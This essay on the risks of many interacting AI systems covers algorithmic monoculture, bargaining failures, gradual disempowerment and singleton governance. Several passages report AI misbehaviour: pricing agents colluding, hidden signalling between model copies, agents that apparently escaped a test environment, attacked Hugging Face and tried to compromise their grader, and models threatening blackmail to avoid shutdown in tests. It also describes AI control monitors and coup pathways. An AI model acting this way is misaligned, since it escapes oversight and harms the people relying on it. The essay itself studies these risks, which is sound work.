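Using a rival's model as the judge removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the judge is still somewhat lenient if the two models make similar mistakes. Developers can reduce this risk by including answers that people have already graded and checking which errors the judge misses.

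### When everyone uses the same good algorithm

Even if many different models exist, everyone may choose the same one because it is the most accurate. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can do harm even without a shared failure of this kind.

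In their model, two firms each hire one person, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. A simplified example shows how the harm arises. Suppose that one applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Whenever a ranking misses her, it puts her so low that a firm using it will not hire her. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

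| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

A firm gains by switching from its own recruiter to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms switch, each one's chance of hiring the candidate falls from 37.5% to 35%, because a second recruiter might notice her when the first did not, while checking the same ranking again adds nothing.

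Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would do better in total if both used recruiters.

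The result does not apply to every accurate algorithm. In the example, if the algorithm found the best applicant 80% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much can be lost to monoculture in a related hiring market and concludes that it does not seem to be a grave risk there.

Job applicants may see this differently from the firms. Kim's team simulated a market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked its interviewees independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but the others could not find a firm that would judge them differently.

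AI developers face a similar choice when they buy or build monitors for their own systems. Each would reasonably want the most accurate one, but if they all used it, any fault it missed would go undetected at every company.

### Could AI systems collude?

An AI checker might also detect a fault and not report it. AI systems can collude, meaning they coordinate against the interests of the people who rely on them, without planning to. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pricing agents based on GPT-4 compete in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate with each other.

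Collusion to hide wrongdoing should be harder in a large and varied group, because one honest member can expose it. Suppose ten AI systems see a theft and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If all ten are copies that reach the same decision, that chance is 80%.

Copies of a model may also be able to pass each other information that outsiders cannot read. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those lists, it developed the same preference. The effect usually did not occur when the second model had a different origin. The experiment involved training rather than conversation, but it gives one reason to prefer a monitor that is not closely related to the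 system it watches.

Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested several defences in *AI Control* (2023). A developer can have a weaker but more trusted model inspect a stronger model's work and send the most suspicious parts to people. If the developer has to use a copy of the stronger model as the monitor, it can test the monitor by planting known faults in the work. A monitor that doesn't report them is incompetent or dishonest, and the developer should stop relying on it.

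The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a real example of many copies acting together. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the program that was grading them. About 95% ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 1,200 agents were running on only two models, both from the same company. The incident therefore doesn't show whether a competitor's model would have joined in or raised the alarm. Conflict between AI systems from rival developers would also create its own dangers.

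### What laboratories have found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, behaved as well as or better than Claude in most of these tests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Some attempts to get a model to break its rules also worked better on Claude than on o3.

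Each company thus learned of weaknesses that were less severe in the other's models. But models from both companies sometimes flattered users and went along with their delusions, and all of them at least sometimes attempted blackmail in an artificial scenario.

Anthropic had tested for blackmail more widely in June 2025, with 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, an AI that managed a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. In a version adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. The scenario left the models few other options, so these rates do not predict how they behave in ordinary use. Tests of misconduct alone also cannot show whether a model that attempts blackmail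 would report another model for doing the same.

Tests between companies have practical limits. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing. A company may also hesitate to let a competitor's AI read its unreleased code or watch its internal agents, even though independent checks could be most valuable there. An outside evaluator could run several companies' models on such material without giving competitors access to it, but the evaluator would still need to know which faults all the models miss.

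## What could go wrong among many AI systems that each obey their owners?

Even if every developer solved the alignment problem, so that each AI did exactly what its owner wanted, the result could still be bad for all the owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If every assistant obeyed its user in this way, people would struggle to get a table anywhere, although many tables would stand empty.

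Hammond and his co-authors divide failures among AI agents, systems that act with some independence towards a goal, into three types:

- miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways
- conflict, in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none
- collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

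Conflict in this sense includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing by competing fleets. Miscoordination should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, but conflict may not, because the owners want different things and more capable agents might pursue those competing goals more effectively.

### Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

Owners with different goals could tell their AIs to negotiate. Because fighting is wasteful, there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. The same is true of states, yet they still go to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, examines what could stop rational leaders from reaching such a deal.

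In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. If the states care only about the average result, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range exists as long as war costs something.

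Private information can hide a deal that both states would prefer to war. If each state in the example believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each values war at $55, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. If each believed it had a 65% chance, each would value war at $45 and they could still agree. Two states cannot both have a 75% chance, so an honest exchange of information ought to help. But each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and each knows this about the other. When Russia warned in July 1914 that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia had a reason to sound firm whatever it intended.

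Sometimes a state cannot prove its strength without losing some of it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

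Even two states that know everything about each other may be unable to make a believable promise. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to. Suppose that in the $100 example a state that attacks by surprise wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55, which is more than half of the money, so at least one state will always be tempted to break the agreement. Peace can hold without a sheriff only if

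p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B,

where p_f is A's chance of winning if it strikes first and p_s its chance if it strikes second. Here the left side is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so peace fails.

Rivals may also fight over a prize that seems impossible to divide, such as a throne that two princes claim, even though drawing lots for it would do less damage than a war. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems, because the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

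The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two causes of war to states racing to build a superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. A state close to success could promise to share the benefits, but after it succeeded, nobody might be strong enough to enforce the promise. Its rivals might therefore attack while they still could, even if its leaders were sincere and their AI obeyed them perfectly.

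### Could AI agents make more reliable promises?

AI agents might overcome some of these obstacles. One side can let the other inspect an agent's code, which is impossible with an ambassador's mind. Hammond's team also describes research on agents that reveal a secret only if they are guaranteed not to end up worse off for doing so. With such a method, Russia and Japan might have entered their military plans into a sealed program that revealed only each side's chance of winning. The program would still have needed a way to check that the plans were genuine. Inspecting an AI's code has a similar weakness. Researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's intentions from its parameters, and an owner could show inspectors one model and then use another.

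If both sides use the same model, each copy might conclude that it should cooperate because the other will choose as it does. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It would also apply only between very similar agents, and it could help them collude as well as avoid conflict.

AI agents that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. A blackmailer whose agent will certainly publish a secret unless the victim pays is more frightening than one who might lose his nerve. An automatic threat can also go off by mistake. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines two countries whose systems watch each other's weapons and automatically answer an attack with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In another version, people make the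 final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information, so everyone still dies.

Hammond and his co-authors do not expect general progress in AI to solve the bargaining problem, because the problem comes from the parties' incentives, and even perfectly skilled negotiators would face it.

### Experiments with interacting models

Researchers have begun to test how language models deal with one another. To test miscoordination, Hammond's team trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as Indian rules required. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, although each correctly followed its own country's rule. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. A message between the cars might have prevented the problem,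 but cars do not always have time to exchange one.

GovSim, a set of simulations by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024), tests conflict over shared resources. In one, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, which is too little for everyone to take 12 again. Other versions use a pasture and industrial pollution. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. The agents did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted each one to consider what would happen if the others took as much as it planned to.

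More capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University (2025) gave models 100 points that they could keep or put into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and shared equally among the players. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its reasoning model o1 contributed 20% of the time. A player gets a higher score by keeping its points, so the additional reasoning may have made o1 better at raising its own score and worse for the group.

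Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models in war games, with each model in turn running eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts at least some of the time, even from a neutral start.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the stakes were imaginary. Newer models might do better or worse. But the experiments show that agents can pursue their assigned goals competently and still produce a result that none of their owners would want.

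### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control of their future without a war or a rebellion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes one way in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which is often only a rough sign of what they want. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented. An AI ordered to reduce reported crime might make crimes harder to report. If this happened in companies, schools and governments, their figures could keep improving while life got worse.

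Christiano's essay has a second part, about AI systems that come to seek influence for themselves. Those systems would no longer be obeying their owners. Critch's stories are closer to the case of obedient AI, at least at the start. In the main one, a network of automated companies gradually takes over production:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing companies turn it into software that advises managers.
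2. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff by itself. Companies that do not use it fall behind, so almost every industry adopts it, and some companies automate even their chief executive's job.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
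4. One company develops a version that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators then have no paper trail to follow.
6. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that the companies harm consumers. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.
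7. People finally agree that the companies' aims threaten them, but by then they depend on the factories for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. Production uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce continues whichever company takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, adds in a comment that the structure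 of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulation, may explain the outcome better than the conduct of any particular firm. Shutting down one dangerous company would not help much if another took its place.

But competition alone would not lead to the last step. A company whose AI truly served its shareholders could automate everything and still stop before destroying the air they breathed. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are networks of parameters that nobody understands, tuned to whatever was productive in the early years. This is a failure of alignment, though developers might not notice it while profits were rising.

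A milder version of the story could happen even with perfect alignment. Suppose a thousand companies have separate owners, and each company can earn its owners $1 million through a process that does $10 million of damage, spread equally over all thousand groups of owners. The owners of one company bear only $10,000 of the damage it does, so they approve the process. When all the companies do the same, every group gains $1 million and loses $10 million. Governments can tax or forbid the process, as they have done with many kinds of pollution, but they have to act while they can still enforce their decisions.

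### When the economy no longer needs people

Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence without any AI seizing power or any sudden leap in capability. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People therefore influence the economy by working and shopping, and can also do so deliberately through strikes and boycotts. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

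Kulveit and his co-authors give several reasons why companies would continue anyway. A firm that insisted on close human supervision would be slower than its competitors. AI is easy to copy, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules for them, while AI has few such costs. The change would also speed up because young people will not spend years learning a job they think AI will soon do.

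People could become disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In the relative case, they grow richer through investments or government payments but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the world is very rich. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the problem harder to correct.

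*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this group of scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But disempowerment could itself interrupt that progress. If millions of people lost their jobs, they might elect governments that slowed automation, at least while their votes still counted.

Oil-rich countries offer some evidence about states that do not depend on their citizens' work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, although later researchers, including Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, dispute that oil is the cause. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, so it is not a full test of what Kulveit's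 team fears.

### What competition selects for

Companies and customers also choose which AI systems to keep and which to replace. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that these choices are enough to start an evolutionary process. Evolution requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how successfully variants spread. AI models vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and the most useful ones spread fastest. If a company gains by using an agent that deceives its competitors or ignores a costly rule, such agents could become common even though no developer intended it.

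Edward Hughes and Aron Vallinder (2024) had groups of models play a game over several generations, in which agents could donate resources to each other and new agents could learn from the most successful old ones. Claude's groups cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4's started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini's often cooperated less than 60% of the time. Selection therefore led to different results in different groups, and how developers trained the models made a large difference. But the groups did not compete against one another, so the experiment does not show whether Claude's cooperative agents would have survived among more selfish ones.

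Markets may also favour traits that do not help the customer. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, agents buying services for people strongly tended to accept the first offer. As a result, answering quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. In a real market, companies that noticed this would invest in speed.

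Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers where such selection might lead. Minds that only work and multiply might outcompete minds that spend time on play, art and friendship. In one of his scenarios, the survivors are conscious but never have any fun. In the other, which his *Superintelligence* (2014) calls "a Disneyland without children", the survivors replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until nobody conscious remains.

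A small difference in growth is enough to begin this process. Suppose that two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 30% a year on it. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its income on its people's welfare, so its wealth grows by 27%. After t years, the slower group's wealth is (1.27/1.30)^t times the faster group's:

| Years | Slower group's share of total wealth |
|---|---|
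| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 30 | 33% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.9% |

If the slower group could keep growing at that rate for a century, it would end up about 24 billion times as rich as it started. It could easily buy manufactured goods, which the economy can produce in ever larger amounts. But the Earth's land does not grow with the economy. If the two groups bid for all of it in proportion to their wealth, the slower group would end up with 9% instead of half. The same could happen to political influence, if money buys it.

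Physical limits would end such rapid growth long before the century was over, and the shares might then stop declining. Spending on people could also stop the decline, because it can raise growth, as education and health care do today. This protection would weaken if AI did nearly all the work, because an educated population would then add little to production.

### Would trade and property protect people?

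Even if AI were better than people at every task, it would not necessarily leave them with nothing, because both can gain when each does what it is relatively best at. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. However, it does not guarantee a living wage. If a copy of an AI costs $2 an hour to run and does a job as well as a person, the person cannot charge much more than $2 an hour for that job. People could still earn more in work where customers insist on a human being, such as sport or religious ministry.

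In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and only about 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had taken over most of their work. Unlike horses, though, people can own investments and live on the income. Hanson develops this possibility in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy that is run by computer copies of human brains and doubles in size every month or so. Humans who owned even a small part of it would quickly become rich, but those who owned nothing would depend on insurance or charity.

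Property rights are useful only if somebody enforces them. In a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson argues that whether powerful robots obey a law that also protects humans matters more than whether they share human values. If the robots relied on the same law to settle their own disputes, robbing people would weaken a law that the robots needed. Working people similarly do not rob retirees, who own a lot and produce little.

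The comparison with the retired is only partly reassuring, since workers expect to grow old and retired people can vote. The powerful have also kept a reliable legal system for themselves while excluding others from it. In the nineteenth century, American courts protected settlers' property while Native American tribes lost most of their land. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that tribes could not sell their land to private buyers. If AI systems obey their owners, people would have more to fear from owners rich enough to change the law than from AIs that break it.

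### Rules and infrastructure for AI agents

Researchers have started to propose systems that would do for AI agents what a sheriff would do for Fearon's gunslingers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, calls for shared systems that can link an agent to the person or company responsible for it, govern how agents deal with each other, and detect and undo harmful actions. Companies have built some of this infrastructure. In September 2025, for example, Google announced a payment protocol in which an agent carries a digitally signed statement of what its user has authorised it to buy. This record makes it easier to decide who should pay for a mistake, but it doesn't prevent authorised purchases from harming third parties.

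Another approach is to limit how closely the agents' economy connects to the human one, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), along with auctions in which each person's agent begins with the same budget, to prevent the richest users from winning everything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contrasts agents limited to a narrow, fixed scope with general-purpose agents under several overlapping authorities. Agents with a narrow scope are easier to supervise, but competition will pressure companies to widen it.

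Financial markets show that rules can slow down automated systems. On 6 May 2010, trading programs worsened a crash in which American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. Regulators soon introduced automatic pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices moved too fast. The pauses work because the exchanges can stop all traders at once, whatever programs they use. No one has comparable power over AI agents that operate across many companies and countries.

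Rules may also fall behind the systems they govern. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments set the goals of AI regulation and license private regulators to compete at meeting them. Critch endorses this as a way to use competition to protect people. The scheme would need close supervision, because a company that could choose its regulator might choose the most lenient one.

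A common rule could also solve the problem of the two growing groups. If both had to spend a tenth of their income on their people, both would grow at 27% and each would keep half the total wealth. But the faster group would gain by moving to a country without the rule, so the rule would have to apply everywhere that group could go.

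## What would a single beneficial AI offer, and what would it put at risk?

A rule can bind every company only if someone can enforce it everywhere. A singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could do that, and the case for a single beneficial AI rests largely on this power. We can assume for now that such an AI would work exactly as people hoped.

A single beneficial AI could end the race between developers, because no rival could overtake a project that spent two extra years on safety. It could also enforce peace between hostile states. If it was certain to punish a surprise attack, neither side would gain from one, and both could keep a bargain they would otherwise be tempted to break. It could also make every company pay for the damage it does to others, wherever the company moved.

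A single AI might also protect things that competition slowly wears away. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) asks how human values might survive among many competing AIs, and links this to Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that makes everyone give up what they care about. Alexander took the name, in a 2014 essay, from a god to whom parents sacrificed their children. He saw a superintelligence with human values as the only lasting way out.

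### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives another reason to want a strong central authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (a mix of benefit and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one by luck, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

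An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had instead allowed anyone to cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would soon make the same discovery, and governments could not remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

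Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He calls the present order the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing secret crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

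Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability. A singleton could deal with some of them better than others:

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What a singleton could do |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Watch people closely enough to stop each attempt |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Nuclear arsenals that cannot survive a first strike | Take the weapons away or punish the attacker |
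| Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming of 15–20°C | Tax or forbid the damage everywhere |
| A useful technology has a deadly effect that nobody expects | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Very little, since even a united world would go ahead |

The last row is a problem for supporters of a single AI, because a superintelligence could itself be such a technology. A united world might check its AI as carefully as it could and still miss a fatal mistake.

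Bostrom doubts that milder measures would be enough against easily made weapons. Halving the number of people willing to use them might reduce the risk by only 5–10%, because some weapons would need just one user. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" as an example of what might work. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings immediately, and an officer can send the police if something looks suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of global output.

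A single AI might do this less intrusively than human officers. It could look only for people making weapons and delete everything else it saw, whereas an officer cannot choose to forget a neighbour's secrets. But people would have to trust that the AI had deleted the rest, and anyone they appointed to check its records could see everything.

Under the hypothesis, a world government could do the policing instead of an AI, and Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could also be enough. The authority would need to prevent acts that almost everyone condemns and resolve disputes that could devastate civilisation, but it could leave taxes, schools and religion to others.

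Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. His argument is a reason to want more of both, and it is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is. The system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might spread within hours or days, so the world might have to start building before it had clear evidence of a threat. Even clear evidence may not be enough. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and eventually dismantled most of their weapons, but the United States and Russia still have enough to cause a catastrophe.

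### Would several misaligned AIs protect people?

People who distrust a single AI sometimes hope that several would restrain one another, even if none of them cared about humanity. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* describes two ways that several AIs could come to exist together. Several developers might build similarly capable AIs at the same time, or one developer might run several because it wasn't sure that any of them was aligned. If the AIs had different goals, people could try to play them off against each other.

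Yudkowsky rejected this hope in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list he wrote in 2022 of reasons to expect that superintelligence will kill everyone. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. His argument is roughly this:

1. Superintelligences with different goals would usually gain more by making a deal than by fighting.
2. They could make their promises reliable by reasoning about each other's code.
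3. People cannot reliably understand the code of a superintelligence, so they could not take part in such deals.
4. Twenty superintelligences would therefore cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

If code that others can inspect helps AIs keep the peace, it also helps them work together against people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises this problem in response to the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, which expresses the hope that many different AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. The AIs might respect those checks among themselves but still treat people as an unchecked government would.

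Rival human powers have behaved in this way. Their rivalry did not protect China in 1900, when eight of them, including Russia, Japan, Britain and Germany, sent a joint force to put down the Boxer uprising. Russia and Japan went to war with each other four years later, and all eight fought in the First World War, though not all on the same side.

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. It lost a lot of territory but stayed independent, partly because neither empire wanted the other to have it. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) expects something similar among AIs. An AI might prevent a rival from exterminating people if it thought the rival would gain more from their extinction than it would.

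But Siam had diplomats who understood both empires, and it controlled land that both valued. People would have similar bargaining power only while AIs still needed their factories, power stations or consent. Human help might decide an even contest between two AIs, but it would matter less as the AIs learned to do without it.

If Yudkowsky is right, having more AIs cannot make up for a failure to align any of them. But that is no reason to prefer one misaligned AI to twenty. His argument is much weaker for systems that people can still understand and switch off, and it does not cover the case where some of the twenty are aligned.

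### A mistake that nobody could correct

After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and other manufacturers used what they learned to build safer jets. With many AI systems, people could learn from failure in the same way. If one city's AI ran its hospitals badly, doctors there could see how other cities did better and switch to another system. If a single AI were in charge everywhere, they would have nothing to compare it with, and perhaps nobody would be able to replace it.

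This advantage depends on surviving the failure. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of the difficulties of alignment would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects that people will have to get superintelligence right "on the first critical try". If the first serious failure killed everyone, no other developers would be left to learn from it.

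A singleton that began well could also go wrong later. Suppose every government has a 1% chance each year of becoming ruinous. If one government rules the world and nobody can remove it once it is ruinous, the chance that it becomes ruinous within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Now suppose there are many governments with the same yearly risk, but foreign pressure and example help people end a ruinous period after ten years on average. In the long run, about 9% of governments would be ruinous at any time.

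These results depend heavily on the yearly risk. If a well-designed AI reduced it to 0.001%, the chance of permanent ruin within a century would be only about 0.1%. Supporters of a singleton need to explain how they could know in advance that the risk was that low.

Bostrom calls a world government a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Supporters of his argument for stronger government therefore have to accept this risk.

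A singleton could also make a moral error permanent without anyone recognising it as an error. In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world, and many respected thinkers defended it. An AI that enforced that year's prevailing opinions would have protected slave owners indefinitely.

Designers could reduce the danger of such lock-in by letting people change the AI's goals, but they would then have to decide who could do so. If only a few people can change its goals, those people have the power of the singleton. Requiring a large majority of humanity to agree would spread that power but make mistakes harder to correct. An AI that controlled what people read could also influence how they voted.

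### Who would control it?

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Dean Ball, whose Strategic Futures team at OpenAI studies how AI could change free societies, explained in a September 2026 essay why this might end. States have relied on soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the administration and workers to pay taxes. Autonomous weapons might replace the soldiers, software might do the officials' work, and data centres might provide the revenue. People could keep voting and still lose most of their influence over the government.

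In August 1991, the leaders of an attempted coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was resisting them. Commanders of the KGB's special forces refused to attack, though an army of obedient machines might have done it, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three main ways in which AI could help a small group to seize power:

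- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law.
- Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve them, and a government or army might then put those systems to work.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

If the world had only one leading AI, outsiders would have no equally capable system to help them look for hidden loyalties or defend themselves. A reader's comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a coup by people could also make it easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to rely on the AI to take over for them and could not easily use other people to control it during the takeover.

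An AI that obeyed its owner would be more useful to a usurper. One that refused to take part in any coup would be safer, but its designers would have to define a coup in advance and anticipate disputes in which each side claimed to be the lawful government.

A multipolar outcome doesn't guarantee that power is widely shared. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, recorded in September 2025, describes a world in which a handful of superintelligent AIs control the robot armies and the information that people see. Kokotajlo wants democratic processes to decide those AIs' values, as part of a better future that he thinks is about 25–30% likely. Ball's concern also applies to a world of many states. If ten countries each had an automated army, perhaps no country would rule the others, but all ten governments might be able to ignore their own citizens.

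Ball would limit how widely power is spread. He points out that the founders of the United States wanted centres of power that would check one another. In his view, a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions would also have the wrong balance. He accepts some collective action against such dangers but wants it to be as narrow as possible. He would make an AI's high-stakes actions traceable to a responsible person or organisation, while letting people use AI anonymously in many other settings. He admits that these principles are in tension. An investigator may discover only after an attack that an apparently harmless use of AI was part of it.

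### Naam's case for plural AI

Naam is more worried about tyranny than about individuals with dangerous tools. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States when he was three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied to its people only after he could read uncensored books in America.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam compares a "Singleton" world, whose safety depends on the excellent design of one AI, with a "Plural" world, whose safety comes from broad access to many AIs. He expects accidents and misuse in the plural world but thinks it would avoid the concentration of power behind some of the last century's worst catastrophes. One such catastrophe was the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people around 1960, after officials had exaggerated harvests to please their superiors. The victims could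 not vote Mao Zedong out.

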